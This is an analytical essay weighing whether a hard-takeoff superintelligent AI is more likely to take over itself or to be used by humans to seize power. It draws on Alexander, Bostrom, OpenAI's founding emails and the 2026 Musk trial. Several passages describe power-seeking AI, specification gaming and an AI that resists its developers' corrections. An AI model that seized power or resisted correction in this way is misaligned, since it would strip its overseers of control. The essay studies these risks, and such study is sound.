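# Misaligned AI or malicious human: which is more likely to control a hard-takeoff AI?

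## What are the two failures, and what decides which is more likely?

Artificial intelligence may one day be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy, research and persuasion. People who study the risks of such *superintelligent AI* mostly worry about two disasters. In one, the AI takes power itself to pursue aims that nobody gave it. In the other, the AI obeys a person who uses it to take power over everyone else. Both look most dangerous if AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability quickly, because governments, rival companies and the public would have little chance to notice and step in.

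The same precautions do not always work against both failures. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for getting AI to do what people want plausibly also make catastrophic misuse by humans easier. So it matters which failure is more likely, and that depends on a few quantities worth separating before estimating them.

### Hard takeoff

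In a *hard takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human-level or weaker to vastly superhuman within days to months, too fast for outsiders to respond. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay against the newly founded OpenAI's plan to share its AI with everyone, describes one in which the AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has started building a ring around the sun by February 1.

The usual mechanism proposed for a hard takeoff is AI that does AI research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a runaway feedback loop as plausible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the whole range of human cognitive work.) In this loop, automated research would produce more AI systems and more efficient ones, which would automate more research, leaving people very little calendar time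 to notice problems and react.

Writers differ on what has to be sudden in a hard takeoff. Alexander defined it as a discontinuity, a jump in ability out of proportion to the research that went in. Shah and colleagues instead assume that ability grows fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, but they put no limit on how little calendar time this could take. Calendar time is what matters for who ends up in control. If an AI's ability grows smoothly over six weeks, a parliament has about as little time to respond as it would after a jump, though the developers may get more chances to test the system along the way.

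### Alignment, and the two problems

An AI's *operators* are the people who decide what to train it to do and who give it instructions. The standard definition of alignment with an operator comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who buys apples because he believes the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because alignment in this sense concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An aligned AI can misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build a misaligned AI by accident.

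This definition doesn't require H to want anything decent. An AI that tries its hardest to help a dictator find dissidents is aligned to its operator. The comparison requires this sense of "aligned", which is narrower than the everyday sense of "aligned with human values". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the point by asking who the *alignment target* is, meaning the group whose goals the AI is supposed to share. If the target is a company's leadership, the AI gives no weight to anyone else. If the target were every being whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside it to wrong, and the argument that alignment by definition invites misuse would fail. They don't conclude from this that the danger of misuse is small in practice.

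*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes two ways an AI could come to have aims its operators never intended. In *specification gaming*, the system learns the goal its designers wrote down, but that goal differs from the one they meant. For example, OpenAI once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The AI scored highest by driving the boat in a circle, crashing repeatedly and setting it on fire, and it ignored the finish line. In *goal misgeneralization*, the system learns a goal that fits the intended one perfectly during training but differs from it in use.

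A *misaligned takeover* occurs when an AI takes decisive power in pursuit of aims its operators did not intend. The argument that this could happen rests on the observation that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An AI that is strong enough to overpower humanity, and wants something humanity would not let it have, therefore has a reason to remove humanity as an obstacle. Christiano's stock example, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, is an AI that wants there to be many paperclips in the long run.

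A misaligned AI would not necessarily try to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" with a closed one such as "have fun tonight", which gives an AI much less reason to seize power. They also grant that an AI with a bundle of competing habits, and no single goal to maximize, might be less drawn to extreme power-seeking. Still, they expect very capable AI to be able to plan, and therefore to recognize that power is useful.

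The comparison rests on a distinction Nick Bostrom drew in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The *control problem* is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, and the *political problem* is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Completely solving the control problem would not solve the political problem, and would arguably make it more urgent. Operators who cannot control an AI cannot use it to carry out any plan, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat sufficient alignment as a precondition for a catastrophe caused by malicious humans.

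Christiano notes that the control problem is slightly wider than alignment, because operators might also cope with an AI whose preferences differ from theirs by locking it in a very secure box. The political problem also has a broader counterpart, called the "AI governance problem" in a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. It covers the norms, policies and institutions for both developing and using advanced AI.

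### What counts as malicious control

*Malicious control* is the case in which a person or small group uses an obedient AI to seize unaccountable power or do mass harm, whatever they believe about their own motives. One route is an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a few people seize a state by relying on AI instead of the soldiers and officials whose support they would once have needed. The culprits need not be the AI's original developers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone who steals a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, is effectively in the designers' position and can retrain it to serve new goals.

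Malicious control of a superintelligent AI differs from ordinary misuse of weaker AI because it involves a *decisive advantage*, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all rivals and governments. A fraudster with a chatbot, or a hacker who uses one to attack a power station, can do serious damage, but police forces, armies and other people's AI are still there afterwards.

Takeover by a well-meaning person is harder to classify. Someone might use an obedient AI to take decisive power for a reason that many people would applaud, such as stopping a reckless rival from launching a dangerous system. This counts as malicious control only if other people can no longer overrule or remove the person. It then counts even when the person is sincere, because outsiders have no good way to verify sincerity and no remedy if it fades. Having one central authority is not enough to count. Bostrom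 uses the word *singleton* for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, and notes that many people's wills could shape the future through such an agency, just as a narrow group could capture it. "Malicious" is a strong word for a sincere usurper, and readers who reserve it for the selfish and the cruel will get a lower probability of malicious control than the definition here gives.

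Humans could also lose influence gradually, without a malicious person or a misaligned AI seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed them as workers, consumers and taxpayers. That need weakens once AI does the work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. The paper argues that this could happen even if every individual AI did what its designers intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes gradual loss of control from a takeover because no single agent brings about a single defining event. A hard takeoff would leave much less time for this erosion, which is one reason to set it aside here, but that doesn't imply it is unlikely in a slower takeoff.

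The established vocabulary does not fit malicious control very well, because it leaves out something close to the central case. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its AI to seize the government, and the AI complies. This is neither misuse nor misalignment, because nobody has acted against the developer's intent. It is not a "mistake" in their sense, since the AI knows what it is doing, and it is hardly one of their "structural risks" either, because one person could have prevented it by acting differently. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are not exhaustive, and they chose them to group remedies that a developer could apply.

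Official reports have a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "malicious use" for crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm, and classes loss of control as a malfunction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung come closer with "AGI misuse catastrophe", in which people use aligned AGI to dominate the rest of humanity, though their discussion also covers ordinary users who trick a system into helping with a weapon. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) uses "human takeover" to mean a person or small group using AI to take over the world. The term doesn't imply malice, so it includes a well-meaning ruler who later submits to checks. It also excludes someone who wants destruction and has no interest in ruling. "Power grab" has the same two problems. Any statistic or argument that uses one of these terms needs some adjustment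 before it applies to the comparison.

### The comparison as a formula

Suppose that a hard takeoff happens and that one AI becomes superintelligent first. Three probabilities then matter.

- *a* is the chance that this AI obeys its operators.
- *s* is the chance that it takes over, if it does not obey.
- *g* is the chance that its operators use it to seize power and succeed, if it does obey.

To keep things simple, *g* counts only seizures of power. Mass harm by someone who seizes nothing would add to it. The two failures sit on different branches, so their probabilities are

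misaligned takeover = (1 − *a*) × *s*

malicious control = *a* × *g*

Malicious control is the likelier of the two when *a* × *g* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *s*. Moving the terms in *a* to one side gives *a* × (*s* + *g*) > *s*, and so the condition is

*a* > *s* / (*s* + *g*)

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, although people have published estimates for some of these quantities. Suppose a disobedient superintelligent AI would take over four times in five, so *s* = 0.8, and the operators of an obedient one would seize power one time in ten, so *g* = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, so malicious control is the more likely failure only if the probability that the AI will obey is above about 89%. If *g* is 0.4 instead, the threshold drops to 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67.

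| Chance the AI obeys (*a*) | Misaligned takeover (*s* = 0.8) | Malicious control if *g* = 0.1 | Malicious control if *g* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Two people who agree about human nature, and so about *g*, can still disagree about which failure is more likely because one of them thinks alignment is hard. They can also agree about alignment but disagree about which failure is more likely because they have different views of human nature. When both *s* and *g* are uncertain, the threshold depends only on their ratio. If they are equal, the threshold is one half, whether both are high or both are tiny.

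In the *g* = 0.1 column, malicious control becomes more likely than misaligned takeover just below *a* = 0.9, where the total risk is about 0.17, compared with 0.45 in the top row. This happens mainly because misaligned takeover becomes less likely. Whenever *s* is larger than *g*, making the AI more obedient lowers the combined probability of disaster, even though it raises the probability of malicious control.

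### What the formula leaves out

The letter *a* represents obedience as all or nothing, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough never to attempt a takeover but too unreliable to carry out a long conspiracy for its operators, in which case neither failure occurs. They also describe the worst combination, where alignment is too weak to do much against a takeover but good enough for a single catastrophic act of misuse. Alignment can also be *static*, meaning that the AI's goals match its operators' goals now, or *dynamic*, meaning that the AI keeps up when those goals change. An operator whose ambitions grew after launch could keep directing a dynamically aligned AI, but one that was only statically aligned would keep pursuing the operator's earlier goals.

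Some developers want their AI to refuse some of their orders. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models, in training them. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, calls this treatment of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature. An AI that followed this rule would be disobeying an order but acting as its developers intended when they trained it. It is probably simplest to count such an AI as obedient and use a lower *g*, although Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

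The three quantities also depend on one another. The formula still holds, because *g* is defined as the chance of a seizure *given that the AI obeys*, but it can give the wrong answer if *g* is estimated from people in general. Suppose half of all potential operators are careful, with a 0.9 chance of an obedient AI and a 0.1 chance of seizing power with it, and half are reckless, with chances of 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are *a* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.3, and multiplying them gives 0.18 for malicious control. The true figure is 0.12, because the reckless operators, who are more prone to seize power, are also more likely to lose control of the AI before they can.

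A human's attempt to seize power with AI can also make a misaligned takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post, argues that anyone who tries to seize a state with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other humans to keep it in check, which makes it very easy for a secretly misaligned system to take over. In that case, what looked at first like malicious human control would end as a misaligned takeover.

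Finally, the formula covers only the first AI. With *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1, the chance that neither failure occurs is 0.83, and other developers will then build superintelligent AIs unless the first operators prevent it. If every later round had the same odds, both totals would rise and the ratio between them would stay the same, but there is no particular reason to expect the same odds. Bostrom notes that a larger pool of competitors is more likely to include at least one team willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, which would mean a lower *a* in later rounds. He also doubts that several AIs would hold each other in check merely because there are several. AIs built from the same template may share the same flaw, and the existence of many competing modern humans did little to protect other hominid species.

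## Why did critics of open AI call a malicious user the lesser worry?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would publish its results and let others use its patents for free. Musk ran SpaceX and Tesla, and Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015), an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, they said they wanted AI to be widespread, with many AIs extending the wills of many people. Levy asked whether this would also empower someone who wanted to do harm, whom he called "Dr. Evil".

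Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. Similarly, he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors." He worried about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a malicious person got hold of it.

Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that Musk and Altman talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI "as if it were a microwave or something." If Dr. Evil ever did use a superintelligent AI, Alexander wrote, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because having anyone at all able to control it would be more than we have a right to expect.

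This remark mixes a claim about severity with one about likelihood. The severity claim is that rule by a villain would be much better than extinction. The likelihood claim is that the first superintelligent AI will probably obey nobody. If that is right, it settles which failure is more likely, whatever human nature is like. Suppose every possible operator is a Dr. Evil who would certainly seize power and succeed (*g* = 1), and that a disobedient AI would take over four times in five. Even then, malicious control is more likely than misaligned takeover only if the AI's chance of obeying is above 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%.

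### Alexander's argument

Alexander expected control to fail partly because he thought takeoff could be fast, an argument he based on evolution. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagined a scale of brain complexity with nematodes at 1 and modern humans at 100, and put cows at 90 and chimps at 99, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall in the last point. He also suspected that human intelligence is limited by things like the width of the birth canal, which don't constrain a computer. Once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from cow level to human level, and then to superhuman level, mostly by simulating more neurons.

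The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge over many generations, while their brains changed little. The comparison suggests that a small difference in brains can eventually have enormous effects, but it provides little evidence about whether those effects would arrive within a month.

Programs rarely do what their programmers want the first time. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch that error, but a superhuman AI with an equally perverse drive might understand that nobody had intended the drive and still resist the patch. Alexander compared the AI to humans visited by aliens who explain that they created us and meant us to eat our children. If the aliens asked us to line up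 to be corrected, we would fight them.

A fast takeoff makes the control problem worse because it limits what developers can learn from testing. They could test the cow-level AI, but a superhuman AI would have many more ways to cause trouble, and good behavior at the lower level might not continue as the AI became more capable. Alexander saw some hope of solving this, but he thought it would take deep thought and a lot of careful testing of weak systems, and therefore time.

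That is why he replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test it for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race by skipping years of tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair.

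Alexander argued that openness risks letting "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". Suppose Dr. Good's team is *L* months ahead of Dr. Amoral's and needs *T* months for testing. It finishes first only if *L* is greater than *T*. If the team publishes everything it learns, *L* falls towards zero, and Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the AI on while Dr. Good's team is still testing.

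Dr. Evil is also at a disadvantage in this race, though Alexander didn't say so explicitly. To rule the world with an AI, he needs one that obeys, so he has to do much the same testing as Dr. Good and will also lose to Dr. Amoral. If he skips the tests, he is in effect another Dr. Amoral. On these premises, malice adds little to the danger, because a careless developer will finish first whether or not he is malicious.

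### The Model T bomb

Alexander opened the essay with a parable. In the 1920s, a group of rich and clever people worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world, since uranium is scarce enough for one country to monopolize. They then discover a bomb that anyone can build from the engine of a Model T Ford. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, it explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The group declares that the danger of monopoly is over and sends instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

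The parable is right about a risk that Altman passed over in his answer to Levy. A careful majority can restrain a criminal, but it can't undo an accident, so it is no protection when a single accident can be fatal. If 100 builders each have an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 63%.

In other respects the parable is a poor model of the choice OpenAI faced. Anyone could get a Model T engine, but the founders soon concluded that advanced AI would need enormous amounts of hardware, which leaves far fewer potential builders. Altman's whole case was that other AIs could defend people against a dangerous one. The parable rules this out without an argument, because a second bomb can't defend anyone against the first (although in a hard takeoff the other AIs may well come too late). The people in the story also mail out a finished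 recipe, whereas OpenAI in 2015 had none and could publish early research and stop later.

Using the parable to rank the two dangers is also a problem. The disaster in the story is an accident, but giving every household the instructions for a bomb that can destroy a hemisphere would have been disastrous even if the bombs were perfectly reliable, because somebody would soon have set one off on purpose.

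### Alexander's concession

Alexander considered whether someone might use an obedient AI to take over, and mostly thought governments would prevent it because they don't like rivals. If a company or person became even a quarter as powerful as the United States government, he expected the government to act, as it had when it threatened to break up Microsoft. He also noted that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage. That is some evidence that people with overwhelming power don't always use it to rule, but this is one case, and the power belonged to an elected government with many people able to object.

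To overpower the government, an AI would have to become more powerful than the US military before anyone could respond. Alexander conceded that if AI could do this and still obey, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". That case is a hard takeoff with an obedient AI, so his ranking of the two dangers depends entirely on AI being hard to control.

His essay mostly compares a hard takeoff where control is difficult with a slow takeoff where control is easy. Treating speed and control separately gives four possible situations.

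| | Control is easy | Control is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | The main worry is who owns AI, and sharing it helps | Alexander hardly discusses this, since he expects people to fix slow-growing AIs as they go |
| Hard takeoff | Dr. Evil is a real danger, and sharing research helps him | Nobody controls the AI, and sharing research makes this more likely |

Alexander opposed sharing research in a hard takeoff whether control turned out to be easy or hard. If it was easy, he wrote of Dr. Evil, "we shouldn't be giving him all our research". His case against openness therefore holds even if he was wrong about control, but his reason for calling the malicious user the lesser worry does not.

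### The founders' side

The founders had a better case than the short answer to Levy suggests. Part of it is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public mainly because Musk later sued the company. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Alexander compared publishing research with keeping it in careful hands, but if Altman was right, the realistic alternative to OpenAI was Google building the AI alone, with no guarantee that Google was Dr. Good.

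Google's lead made that plausible. Musk told the court in 2026 that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, but it explains the fear that an owner who didn't mind AI replacing people could use a perfectly obedient AI to bring that about. Such an owner fits neither Dr. Evil nor Dr. Amoral very well.

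DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, worried Musk even more. In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher who had reported to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called most of what the emails say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but much poorer evidence of what DeepMind would have done with a superintelligent AI.

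Altman's reply to Levy also covered more than Alexander acknowledged. Altman mentioned an AI going "off the rails" in the same sentence as Dr. Evil getting hold of one, and he wanted many AIs as a check on both. In the formula's terms, the founders were betting that openness would lower both *s*, the chance that a disobedient AI succeeds in taking over, and *g*, the chance that an operator does. Alexander argued that openness would lower *a*, the chance that the first superintelligent AI obeys anyone. Both could be true, and the result would then depend on the sizes of the effects.

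The founders' bet depends on the AIs being fairly equal. In a draft answer to *Wired* in March 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check, though he wouldn't claim OpenAI had all the answers. In a hard takeoff, a lead of a few weeks could put the first AI so far ahead that the number of other AIs would matter very little. Bostrom's doubt about AIs that share the same flaw also applies, especially if they all come from the same published design.

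Published ideas are also most useful to whoever has the computers to exploit them, and in those years that was Google. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, estimated in July 2017 that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. Complete openness might therefore have most helped the company that OpenAI's founders least wanted to win.

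### "It will make sense to start being less open"

Musk and his colleagues read Alexander's essay soon after it appeared. On January 2, 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis is named as the sender in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reprints emails from public records. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered the same morning.

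Sutskever summarized the argument fairly and did not dispute it. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous" with an enormous amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. The hardware condition narrows the source of the danger from everyone with an internet connection to a few rich organizations. He also replaced Alexander's "careless" with the harsher "unscrupulous", but the danger he described is still an unsafe AI rather than an obedient one controlled by a malicious person.

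His solution was for OpenAI to "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruiting. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, within an hour of Hassabis's original message.

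Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but the private plans had never been quite that open. In November 2015, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in a blog post to argue that Musk had always known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

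Alexander had guessed at something like this near the end of his essay, where he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate gamble to bring in outside researchers and help the careful side catch up. Publishing early to recruit, then stopping before the research becomes dangerous, is a reasonable way to carry out that gamble if the developers can tell when to stop. A hard takeoff makes this difficult, because the last safe moment to publish may be only weeks before the AI becomes superhuman.

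Keeping the science secret could also increase the risk from a malicious human. Altman's protection against Dr. Evil was that many people would have AIs of similar strength. If OpenAI stopped sharing the science and still reached superintelligent AI first, that protection would disappear, and everyone else would have to rely on the character of the people running OpenAI and on whatever rules bound them.

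### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

The founders faced this problem in 2017, after deciding that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise the money. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He had in mind a board that would grow to twelve or sixteen people, where he would have about a quarter of the influence.

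Sutskever and Brockman nearly agreed, but on September 20 they changed their minds and sent Musk and Altman an email, which OpenAI (2024) published. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them that it mattered a great deal to him, and they worried that he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary." OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

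Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He left OpenAI's board early the next year.

OpenAI published these emails while fighting Musk in court. They show that the founders took little comfort from good intentions, even those of a colleague they admired, but not that Musk or anyone else planned to seize power. The founders objected to the opportunity to seize power, and they thought a person's aims might change once that opportunity was real. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pushing on the question of control. They had joined a project meant to prevent a dictatorship, yet for fairly ordinary reasons they came close to accepting terms that they believed could lead to one. Their case is a warning that stated principles may not constrain operators much when money and a valued partnership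 are at stake.

This doesn't mean the founders had come to think malicious control was the more likely failure. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into the safety and control problem, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

### The 2026 trial

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the original nonprofit mission, and it went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The broadcaster DW reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict therefore did not address which side had been truer to OpenAI's purpose, so the testimony is more useful here.

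Musk compared a superhuman AI to a very smart child who grows up. "You can't control that child", he said, but you can instill good values. This is close to Alexander's premise about control, though in 2015 Musk had talked about AI as an extension of human will. Musk also said that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping it away from profit-seekers. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he later acknowledged his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

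Altman testified that the founders hadn't thought AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. According to Altman, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was Musk's opponent in the case, but the question applies to any single owner of a powerful AI, since even a trustworthy owner will eventually need a successor.

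Other witnesses raised doubts about Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report testimony from Helen Toner, a former director, that the board dismissed Altman in 2023 over a pattern of behavior that included "his resistance of board oversight." Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo that year describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest. He returned to the job within days of his dismissal, and Toner lost her board seat. Whoever was right about his conduct, the board had the formal power to remove OpenAI's chief executive, but its attempt to do so failed.

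Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's only expert witness on AI itself, told the court about both failures. He listed misalignment and a winner-take-all contest among the risks of AI development, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. But The Mendocino Voice reported that the judge had barred him from giving an opinion on how likely a catastrophe was, so the jury never heard an estimate from him.

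## Does a hard takeoff leave anyone in control?

Alexander's ranking of the two dangers depended on a hard takeoff, but his evolutionary argument gave little reason to expect the takeoff to last months rather than decades. Later writers have specified more precisely what would have to be true for AI to improve that fast.

### How AI could speed up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, data and other improvements that need no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

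The software loop is the most likely route to a hard takeoff because it runs on computers that developers already own. Training a leading model takes about three months, and developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster. Manufacturing a new stock of chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

Software can only improve so far on fixed hardware. Davidson and colleagues guess that there is room for about 12 orders of magnitude of *effective compute* beyond the first AI to match top human experts. Effective compute is the computing power that would give the same abilities without any improvement in methods. It grew by about three orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 language models, so 12 would allow four more jumps of that size. The estimate is very uncertain, and nobody knows how superhuman an AI would be after four such jumps beyond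 human experts.

Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because chips are limited and training takes time. That leaves a takeoff over months, which is at the slow end of what counts as a hard takeoff.

### When progress accelerates

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual mathematical model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does per unit of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available for research. The amount of AI research labour is then *C* × *A*, and

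increase in *A* per unit of time = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ describes how well research scales with the number of researchers. It is below 1 if doubling their number less than doubles their progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. If *C* stays fixed, the powers of *A* combine to give

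increase in *A* per unit of time = constant × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if *r* > 1, which means λ > β. The benefit of having more AI researchers has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before, so every doubling takes the same time when *r* is exactly 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months, about as long as effective training compute has recently taken to double. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000, which is roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

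| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer than the last | 42 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 30 months |
| 1.1 | 7% less time than the last | 22 months |
| 2 | half as long as the last | 6 months |

The bottom row follows a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find (λ = 1 and β = 0). In his example, efficiency doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this.

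Davidson and colleagues instead measure the returns to research as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input. This is λ/β in Ord's notation, and it also has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own.

Acceleration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff. A ratio of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes *r* = 1.1 and puts AI in the 22-month row of the table. Progress would accelerate, but a government would still have nearly two years to notice one jump. If automation instead made research ten times faster at the outset, ten doublings would take about four months even at *r* = 0.9, without acceleration. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of ordinary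 progress every year.

Ord's main addition to the model is the *generation time*, the time each trip around the loop takes. In the equation, AI improves itself continuously, but real developers have to train each new system. In the bottom row of the table, the tenth doubling would take about four hours, far less than any large training run. Efficiency can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times fall towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks AI would more plausibly settle into fast but steady exponential growth and later level off. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord thought self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but still found one credible.

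### The case against an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the claim that machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary, and that its defenders haven't provided the evidence it needs. One reason for doubt is that research usually gets harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in chips also fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and capacity kept doubling about every two years because the industry spent vastly more on research.

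The chip figures are still compatible with acceleration, however. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which matches the figure that Davidson and colleagues use as evidence for acceleration. Better chips would also increase the number of AI chip designers, which they didn't do for human designers.

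Thorstad's best reply is probably that past returns may not last, and research could stop yielding much long before AI becomes vastly superhuman. Ord partly agrees, because returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

Bottlenecks are a more immediate problem. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes arbitrarily fast and the other tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Experiments are an obvious candidate for the slow tenth, because they need computing power, and adding a million AI researchers doesn't add any. Human approval is another candidate. Bottlenecks also make an explosion harder to see coming. Automating half of AI research could at most double its speed, while automating 99% could make it up to a hundred times faster, so most of the speed-up might arrive when automation is nearly complete.

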